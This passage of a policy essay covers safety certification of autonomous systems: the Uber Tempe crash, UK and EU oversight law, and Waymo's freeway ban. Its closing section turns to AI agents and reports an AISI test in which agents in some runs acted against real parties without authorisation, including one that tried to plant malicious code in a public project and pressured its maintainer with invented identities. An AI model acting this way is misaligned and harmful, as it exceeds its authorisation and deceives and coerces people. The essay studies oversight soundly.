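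The evidence for the model is still limited. It comes from a literature review and 20 interviews with people in the ministry and industry, and Spayne and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary. Cranfield University, where Spayne did the research, reports that he refined the model through the interviews and was testing it in workshops before final publication, with the project due to end in June 2026. Interviews and workshops can show whether experts understand the procedure and which steps it lacks, but testing whether it separates safe systems from dangerous ones would require applying it to real systems and comparing the results with what happened later.

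The Royal Navy funded the research, and Spayne was a weapon engineer in the navy. According to Defence IQ's *Peter Spayne*, he has since founded a consultancy on adopting AI and autonomy. Despite these ties, Spayne and colleagues are cautious about the technology. They think that some systems will never qualify, and that buying systems meant to be autonomous most of the time is not viable today. Most of their interviewees, including people who knew particular naval weapons in detail, confused autonomy with ordinary automation. An official who made the same mistake might accept the two old certificates for a system that needs the third.

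### What an official needs in order to decide

Suppose a naval officer may accept the risk of a crewless patrol boat if it is expected to cause at most one death in 200 years of operation, and an admiral must decide on anything higher. The engineers' best estimate is one death in 500 years, but they think one in 50 years and one in 5,000 years are just as likely. The officer can accept the risk if the decision is based on the best estimate. If it is based on the average of the three rates, which is about one death in 135 years, the admiral must decide.

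An officer who receives only the best estimate would not even know that the decision might be someone else's. To decide properly, an official needs at least the following:

- an estimate of the residual risk for the whole system, in the same unit as the limit;
- the range around that estimate;
- the assumptions that nobody has tested, such as how the boat's cameras perform in sea fog;
- the objections of someone who didn't build the system and doesn't depend on its approval;
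- the power to refuse, to ask for more tests or to restrict the operating domain.

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The inquiry also concluded that the officials who approved the launch, and could have stopped it, did not know that the engineers who worked on the boosters still opposed it because of the cold, even though doubts had been put in writing.

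An independent adviser helps only if they examine the evidence, and the adviser on the Nimrod safety case did not do this properly. As a precaution, the strongest critic can write a page that goes to the official unedited. This takes little effort, though an unfounded worry will sometimes cause delay.

Without the power to refuse, the other four items don't matter much. If an officer has to approve the boat whatever the evidence, the signature only gives people someone to blame. The officer must also be able to use the power in practice. If superiors judge the officer only by whether the boat sails on time, refusing will clearly count against the officer, while nobody will see the deaths it prevents. An officer who expects blame for accidents but none for delay will refuse too often. It therefore seems sensible to judge officials by the quality of the reasoning they recorded at the time,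 rather than by whether an accident followed.

### The Ministry of Defence's rules for AI

*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's directive on developing and using AI in defence, requires risk owners to judge throughout a system's life whether the evidence is adequate. Where uncertainty is considerable, they must understand it and explain the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. The armed forces must not adopt a system if the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

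The level of approval depends on an ethical risk rating, which includes physical harm:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The individual command, which may delegate |

The directive recommends, but does not require, basing the level of approval on residual risk, which it defines as the risk that remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended". This definition is a problem when one of the controls is a person. Suppose targeting software proposes 10,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and an operator has to reject the wrong ones. If the operator works as intended, no wrong target gets through, and the rating may be minor. If the operator misses 30%, as supervisors in some experiments did, 30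 wrong targets get through, and the decision should go to the top of the ministry. Officials should base the rating on how reliably people have performed the task in tests.

The Ministry of Defence extends responsibility for a system's behaviour beyond the operator and the duty holder. Each organisation must identify people who answer for particular contributions, such as the correctness of the training data, and must state who is ultimately responsible for using the system. Designers must also show that there is no "accountability gap", meaning that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* likewise states that accountability for military effects can never pass to a machine.

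Spreading responsibility makes it harder to blame everything on the operator, but it may also mean that everyone answers for a part while nobody considers the whole system. A data manager might confirm that the images are correctly labelled, and a tester might confirm that the network passed its tests, without either noticing that all the images came from calm seas. The person with ultimate responsibility has to look for gaps like this.

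It is unclear how well the rules work in practice. The ministry called them an aiming point in 2024 because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't comply with a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the added risk. Each defence organisation has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers make sure processes exist but do not test or certify systems, and people at local level manage most risks. The ministry considered its implementation "at a formative stage". *AI and Defence*, by the lawyer Whittaker, reports that a newer handbook for practitioners sets out how to escalate problems, but that its material on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when he wrote.

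An organisation can close an accountability gap on paper by naming someone responsible, but giving that person control is much harder, as a crash in Arizona showed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds:

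| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Assumed to be stationary or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed to be stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer round it |
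| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, so the software registered an emergency |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have needed to track her continuously to predict that she would cross, because it assigned no expected destination to pedestrians away from a crossing.

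When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard or the supervisor time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at the software's permitted maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact could have cut that to less than 20 mph, if we ignore the time brakes take to build up force.

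Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and KPBS (2019) reports that Tempe police concluded she had been watching it. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to it and was reading work messages on another phone.

The NTSB found that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The arithmetic supports this. The car was travelling at 20 metres per second and needed about 22 metres to stop under full braking. To stop in time, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds would have had to notice Herzberg 2.6 seconds before impact, and one who takes 2.7 seconds, the average in the takeover experiments, 3.8 seconds before. The radar had detected her even earlier, but the car sounded no alert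 until about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for Vasquez to react.

Several other safeguards could also have prevented the death or made it less likely:

| Safeguard | Position on the night | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watching the road | Looking down for about five seconds | Vasquez |
| Second person in the car | Uber had switched to one | Uber |
| Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | Uber |
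| Hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash | Excluded by design | Uber |
| Checks on whether supervisors paid attention | Cameras installed, footage rarely reviewed | Uber |
| Official review of the test plan | None | Arizona |

Removing the second person also gave the remaining operator more to do. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the software, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet. Better safeguards were practicable, because Uber adopted them after the crash. It put a second person back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time, made Volvo's automatic braking available and let its own software brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

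Before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but in one a safety driver had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona's authorities told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies.

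The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its supervisors ineffectively and failing to address their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision as contributing causes. The agency does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

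Prosecutors treated the company and the supervisor differently. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No manager faced charges for removing the second person from the car or switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

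### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

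One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Investigators and the press blamed the operators for misreading the situation, though the control room display was misleading. Elish thinks automation makes such cases more common because it leaves people formally in charge while taking away much of what they need to control the system.

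One objection to excusing inattentive supervisors is that they accept a real duty. Uber trained and paid Vasquez to watch the road, and a pedestrian crossing it depended on her doing so. A lifeguard's job is also dull, but few people would excuse a lifeguard who watched television while a swimmer drowned. The NTSB found that fatigue, intoxication and inexperience played no part in the crash. If supervisors bore no responsibility for inattention, an approval that relied on them would be even harder to justify.

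This is convincing about Vasquez's own conduct, but it doesn't address Elish's complaint about everyone else. We can hold Vasquez responsible for looking away and Uber responsible for making her the last safeguard, because blaming one doesn't require blaming the other less. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. A company that knows people typically behave this way and removes the protection against it shares responsibility for the harm that follows.

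A useful test is whether another competent person in the same position would probably have failed too. In the test-track experiment described earlier, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle even though they were looking at it and had their hands on the wheel. Punishing one of them would be unfair and wouldn't make the next driver any better. Vasquez's case is harder because many people's attention would have drifted during a long shift alone in the car, but most would know not to stream a television programme.

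The threat of punishment also has a limited effect on safety. As an invented example, suppose that supervisors miss 30% of a car's dangerous errors, a third of them because of phones and other avoidable distractions and the rest through ordinary lapses. If the threat of prosecution ended all the avoidable distractions, supervisors would still miss 20%. An automatic brake that handled three-quarters of the original 30% would reduce the figure to 7.5% without any prosecutions. Vasquez could put her phone away, but she couldn't switch the Volvo's automatic brakes back on, so it matters that companies also have something to lose.

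The duty-holder system suggests fixing this by naming a person responsible for each safeguard before testing starts. Removing the second person from Uber's cars would then have required a named manager to accept the added risk in writing, with an estimate of its size. That manager might still have agreed, since two people cost more than one. But it would have been clear who was responsible for the decision, and a prosecutor could have considered the manager's role as well as the operator's.

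### Drivers and companies in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of the responsibility from the person in the car to the company. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales had proposed the main legal roles in a joint report. One is the "user-in-charge", someone who sits where they could drive while the car drives itself. They are immune from prosecution for how the car drives, so they commit no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. The immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in time.

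Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which answers for how the car drives. Regulators can fine this company, order it to correct a fault or suspend the authorisation. The company and its managers can face prosecution for giving the regulator false safety information or withholding safety information. For cars with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator has further duties, including overseeing journeys. A remote assistant's employer would therefore have legal duties of its own.

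The Act also doesn't count a car as self-driving if somebody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car like Uber's in Tempe therefore couldn't be authorised, and its supervisor wouldn't get the immunity. This avoids one kind of moral crumple zone, because a company can't obtain authorisation by promising that somebody will watch the road. But the user-in-charge could still be left with the blame after a takeover request that many people would be too slow to answer, so the length of the warning matters a great deal.

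Injured people have a separate route to compensation. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove which of the network, the sensor or the maintenance caused the accident.

The authorisation scheme is not due to be fully in force before 2027, so the safety drivers in London's robotaxis in 2026 have no user-in-charge immunity. Their position under the ordinary law is not entirely clear. The government's code of practice for trials expects them to be ready to take over at any time, which suggests that they count as drivers. But courts have generally understood driving as using the controls to direct a vehicle, and a safety driver might go an hour without touching them.

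The standard of conduct is uncertain too. Careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, but that driver is steering and has a foot on the pedals. A court would have to decide whether to compare a safety driver with that driver or with a competent supervisor, who reacts more slowly. Someone in London who did what Vasquez did would probably face prosecution under either standard. The choice would matter for a safety driver who was watching the road but braked a second too late. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing to pay for their safety drivers' legal defence and to preserve all recordings, although no agreement can protect a driver from conviction.

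### The EU's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and divides the work between the provider and the organisation using the system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the risk is serious enough.

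The Act's word "authority" gives the overseer something like the approving official's power to refuse. The Act also makes the company responsible for choosing and supporting that person, so an employer that left one untrained worker to watch a system all night could be in breach even if the worker had promised to stay alert.

These articles apply to only some autonomous systems. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws, though the European Commission must take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes certain new rules for them. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The oversight duties would apply, for example, to software that acts as a safety component in managing road traffic or a gas network.

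The EU has also delayed the duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Neither article limits how many errors an overseer may miss. A company could appoint a trained person with a stop button and the authority to press it, and that person might still miss three errors in ten. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risk, so a regulator could demand measurements of how well overseers perform. Unless regulators do so, a company could appoint an overseer without showing that this made the system any safer.

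## Monitoring after approval and restricting use

Approval depends on predictions about how a system and its overseers will perform. Once the system is in use, the authority can compare those predictions with what happens and, if they were wrong, narrow or withdraw the approval. California narrowed Waymo's approval in this way in November 2026, when it barred the company's driverless taxis from its freeways, although their crash record on ordinary streets was far better than human drivers'.

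### Which signals come early

Deaths and serious injuries matter most, but they are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Suppose an update makes a fleet 25% more dangerous in every respect. If its cars normally brake hard 400 times a month, the count rises to 500, far more than chance would explain. If the fleet normally causes three serious injuries a year, it would take about 20 years to distinguish the increase from chance.

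| Signal | Time needed to show a problem | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | Years | There are too few to compare software versions or cities |
| Minor crashes | Weeks or months | A growing fleet has more of them even if it drives better |
| Near misses, such as hard braking | Days or weeks | The company usually chooses what counts as one |
| Rule violations | Days or weeks | The count depends on who is there to see them |
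| Requests for remote help | Hours or days | Fewer requests may mean a better car or a less cautious one |
| Return of a fault after an update | Weeks or months | A quiet period may be luck |

Crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven or encounters. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California by 19 November. The California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only autonomous vehicle company with a deployment permit, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest.

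Companies can also improve some of these numbers without improving the car. A company that tells its safety drivers to wait a little longer before taking over will record fewer takeovers. After the San Francisco power outage, Waymo changed its software so that cars send fewer requests for help during a blackout. An authority can guard against this by comparing requests for help with traffic violations. If both fall, the cars have probably improved, but if requests fall while violations rise, the cars have probably become less cautious.

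Violations are especially useful because outsiders can record them. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all affected cars had new software to stop them illegally passing school buses. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district had listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after the supposed fix. Crash statistics would not have revealed these violations, because a car that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody.

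It also helps to group events by what the car did, regardless of the setting. In the school-bus cases, cars that had stopped or were stopping drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes how, in May 2026, a Waymo stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of him behind crossing traffic, and then drove on into a collision. In both situations, the car first responded correctly and then set off too soon. Only Waymo can find out whether the two faults share a software cause, but an authority is unlikely to ask if it files one under buses and the other under police.

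### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its cars then repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
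| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles and updates their software |
| Late July | Passengers return to the freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic, and Waymo narrows where its cars may drive |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from all its freeways |
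| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

A software recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, and the cars need not return to a workshop. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars entered construction zones in the spring because they failed to recognise them or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update was meant to correct both faults and slow the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

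All the cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo says in the filing that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives late July. The company may have driven without passengers first. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it extended the service to Austin in September. If there were no entries in August and September, the fix would have looked successful just as the company expanded.

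On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that crews could clear debris when a Waymo tried to get past. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly used the shoulder. According to the Highway Patrol, several officers had to block it with their cars and had no communication with the company (*Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, Freedom Bunker, 2026).

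Waymo responded the same day by limiting its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but Tiền Phong reports that three more entered construction zones on 9 November. The company took driverless cars off freeways only after that, first in California and then in its other markets. By 30 November it still had no permanent fix.

### Why the order and the crash record can both be right

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, found that driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo answers that the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company's description of "largely isolated incidents". Waymo can also point to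 its 95% reduction in serious crashes.

That reduction applies only to ordinary streets. Even a comparison that included freeways would have missed these events, because it counts crashes and no Waymo crashed in them.

The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that the entries were harmless. The recall filings list 24 entries. If these were independent, 24 collision-free entries would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 12% of entries end in a collision. Seven happened on the same day, so they weren't independent, and the evidence is even weaker.

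The overall average could hide a serious hazard, as a rough calculation shows. The eleven autumn entries took place within 40 days, a pace of about 100 a year. If one in 100 seriously injured a road worker or passenger, that would add one serious crash a year. At its mileage in the spring of 2026, Waymo would have about two serious crashes a year on ordinary streets, where human drivers would have 43. The extra crash would raise Waymo's total by nearly half, giving road workers good reason to complain, but it would reduce the company's advantage over human drivers only from 95% to about 93%.

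Waymo's best defence is that its software drives about as many miles in a year as 15,000 average Americans. One driver who entered closed freeway lanes 24 times would certainly lose their licence, but people enter closed lanes too, and the software may do so less often per closure. To find out, the regulator would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly, and how often human drivers enter the closed lanes when they reach a closure.

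Even a favourable comparison wouldn't make the order unreasonable. The DMV was responding to a specific fault that the company had identified, claimed to have fixed and then seen again, and it could prevent the harm while leaving most of the service running. Under a criterion such as absence of unreasonable risk, a good overall record doesn't excuse a known fault. "Isolated" is also a poor description of eleven entries in 40 days, after a recall intended to prevent them.

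### Evidence for reopening the freeways

The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. Potter reports that it has given no timeline. One possible test is whether the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter. By the formula used for miles without a death, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 encounters with no entries, or about 4,700 with one.

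Whether that is strict enough depends on how often the cars meet a closure. If the fleet meets 100 a day, a rate of one in 1,000 still means an entry every ten days, or about a third of the autumn pace. Showing that the fleet makes no more than one entry a year would take about 110,000 encounters without an entry, or three years of driving. Waymo therefore also needs to make entries less dangerous, and to show that a car which ends up behind the cones notices, slows down and stops clear of workers. It can test this on a closed track.

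Supervised driving could supply the 3,000 encounters. The order bars only driverless cars, and *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If 100 cars each pass two closures a night, they would reach 3,000 encounters in 15 nights.

But those encounters may not be independent. Suppose all the cars pass the same 20 closures in one night, and crews set up 20 new ones the next day. After 15 nights the cars have met only 300 different closures. If cars with the same software all respond to a closure in the same way, the test shows only that they enter fewer than one closure in 100. The regulator should therefore count each closure once and require a mix, including lanes closed by cones, patrol cars and work vehicles, some at night and some in rain.

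The specialist also makes entries harder to count. A good specialist will brake before the car crosses the cones, so the count of completed entries could be zero however badly the software drives. Waymo could replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, and count the unclear cases as entries. Counting every takeover as a failure would be too harsh, because people also take over when the car would have been fine. Somebody outside the company should check a sample.

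Simulation is better for checking that old mistakes don't return. Engineers can recreate all 24 entries, vary the spacing of the cones, the traffic and the light, and reject any software version that drives into the closure. They can run millions of these tests, but the tests can't replace encounters with real closures. Waymo presumably also tested its June update in simulation before it sent the cars back.

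Police traffic breaks are too rare in ordinary driving for either approach to give good numbers. The Highway Patrol could stage them on a closed road. If the car handled 60 staged breaks without a mistake, that would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in 20. This is a modest result, but much better than the present evidence.

If the tests succeed, the regulator could reopen the freeways to Waymo's cars in stages, with a stopping rule set in advance. Suppose it bars the cars again if they enter two of the first 500 closures they encounter. A fleet that enters one closure in 100 would trigger the rule 96% of the time, while a fleet that enters one in 1,000 would trigger it only 9% of the time. The rule works only if Waymo reports the closures its cars passed correctly as well as those they entered.

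### A narrow restriction or full suspension

Under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can impose targeted operating restrictions instead of suspending a permit. The rules also add broader data reporting and standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can tell a company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. In the San Francisco outage, Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend its service after requests for help rose sharply.

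The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023. On 2 October, a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV judged the vehicles unsafe for public operation and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this account. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

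The two cases differ in ways that support the different decisions. A Cruise car could pull over with a person underneath it on any street, so keeping Cruise off certain roads would not have removed the danger. The department also doubted that Cruise had told it the truth, and a restriction is hard to enforce if the authority can't trust the company's reports. Waymo's fault mainly endangers people on freeways, where a car traveling at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it would have at 25 mph.

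Suspending Waymo completely would also have created a safety risk. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles that passengers switch from Waymo to human-driven cars on ordinary streets. The freeway ban creates a similar risk, since slower or more expensive trips may lead some passengers to use other services. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change the length and price of rides compared with Uber or Lyft.

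The best argument for a wider suspension is that the fault may also affect driving off the freeway. Road crews close lanes on ordinary streets too, and the crash involving the officer's hand signal happened at a junction. The DMV should therefore check how Waymo's cars handle closures and police directions on those streets before assuming the restriction covers the whole problem.

The car also has to be able to follow a restriction. On 6 November, Waymo tried to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but the attempt failed within three days. In an earlier recall over flooded roads, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April as an interim measure, according to NHTSA. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. A ban on all freeways is easier to follow because the map shows where they are, but it still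 depends on correct routing. Routing failed in October 2025, when a Waymo not qualified for freeways stopped on US 101.

Narrow restrictions also let an authority act early, for example by closing one type of road to a company's cars for a month after a few near misses. If the authority can only shut the company down, it will hesitate until the evidence is overwhelming, and the company will have more reason to hide early signs of trouble. But an authority may keep adding small restrictions when the real problem is that the company can't find its own faults. After two failed fixes for the same fault, the authority should examine how the company tests and releases software as well as where the cars drive.

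### Approving updates again

Updates can invalidate old evidence, but requiring full approval for each one would leave known faults on the road during the review. California already handles some changes slowly. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved a larger operating domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The state's utilities commission also had to approve the related passenger safety plan, which it did nearly nine months later, on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). By contrast, Waymo installed its June freeway update in 13 days, and American law doesn't require NHTSA to approve a recall remedy before the company installs it.

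Nine months is far too long for an urgent fix, but the quick one didn't work. A sensible procedure would depend on what the update changes:

- If it doesn't affect driving, the company records it.
- If it changes how the car drives in the same operating domain, the company repeats a fixed set of tests, including every past failure, informs the authority and releases the update in stages.
- If it is meant to correct a fault that led to a recall or restriction, the authority reviews the evidence before the affected function returns.
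- If it adds a type of road, a new vehicle or different weather, the company applies for a new approval.

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from a bad version but reveals only fairly common faults. At the autumn pace, the whole fleet made about eight freeway entries a month. If 5% of the cars had the faulty version, they would make one every two and a half months on average, and the company would have to wait more than seven months for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With half the fleet, the wait would be about three weeks. The first stage therefore needs a lot of targeted testing as well as ordinary driving.

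Dynamic certification goes further by making every approval provisional. The authority approves a particular version for a particular operating domain on stated assumptions, then widens, narrows or withdraws the approval as evidence arrives. Topcu and colleagues' idea of provisional verification is similar.

The case for monitoring after approval is that approval before use inevitably relies on limited evidence. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy ordinary-sized vehicles. Even with no failures in the 50,000 driverless miles, an authority could conclude with 95% confidence only that failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. With so little evidence, it can reasonably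 make approval depend on how the vehicles perform in use. The company would also get its fixes and expansions approved sooner.

One objection to relying on monitoring after approval is that the public becomes part of the test, although that is true of any early deployment. A more practical objection is that the authority needs engineers who can interpret a constant flow of data, most of which belongs to the company. Frequent small decisions can also let safety decline gradually. If the authority accepts each update as long as it looks no more than 5% more dangerous than the previous one, 20 updates could make a car more than two and a half times as dangerous. Comparing every version with the same benchmark prevents this.

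Dynamic certification is probably worth adopting if widening an approval is harder than narrowing it. The company would have to stop using a function as soon as it crossed a limit set in advance, such as two entries into closed lanes, even if nobody had proved an imminent hazard. Restoring the function would require new evidence and a named official's decision. This would sometimes halt a safe service because of bad luck, and the authority would have to take that into account when setting the limits.

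## Applying the procedure to general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A programmer might ask one to repair a website, and the agent could then work for hours, choosing every step itself. That makes it an autonomous system in the same sense as a driverless taxi. But neither American nor European law requires an authority to approve a general-purpose agent before release, and almost every certification task would be harder for an agent than for a vehicle.

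### No agreed domain, exposure or benchmark

A taxi's permit can list streets, speeds and weather, but an agent with internet access can reach most public computers, and its user can ask for anything they can describe. Limiting the agent's permissions helps less than it seems to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, several participants described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more there than anyone expected. For example, an agent told to correct one date might rewrite the whole file without exceeding its permissions. The operating domain would therefore have to include what the user meant, which no permission system can fully check.

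General-purpose agents also have no standard unit of exposure like the mile for cars. An assessor could count harm per task, per hour or per command, and the choice can change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose one agent completes 1,000 short tasks of 10 commands each, another completes 100 long tasks of 1,000 commands each, and each deletes one important file. The second agent's rate of deletions is ten times the first's when measured per task, but a tenth of the first's when measured per command.

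Police records give a rough human benchmark for driving, but no public authority counts how often programmers delete the wrong database or publish a faulty program. Even a good count would cover only work people do, and companies also give agents jobs they would never hire a person to do, such as trying thousands of variants of a program overnight.

Developers produce new versions of general-purpose agents faster than evaluators can gather evidence about the old ones. Outside evaluators were assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its successor Astra was already causing concern in August, and by November the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. A new version can also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and let some employees use. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment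 tests had not captured, partly because a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a deployment risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave seven models a security challenge in simulated computer networks and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in 10 of those runs acted against real people and organisations on the internet without authorisation. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

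Ten in 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. The formula for that interval treats the runs as independent trials of one system, but they were trials of seven. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions and attributes two of them to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which gives these figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
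|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
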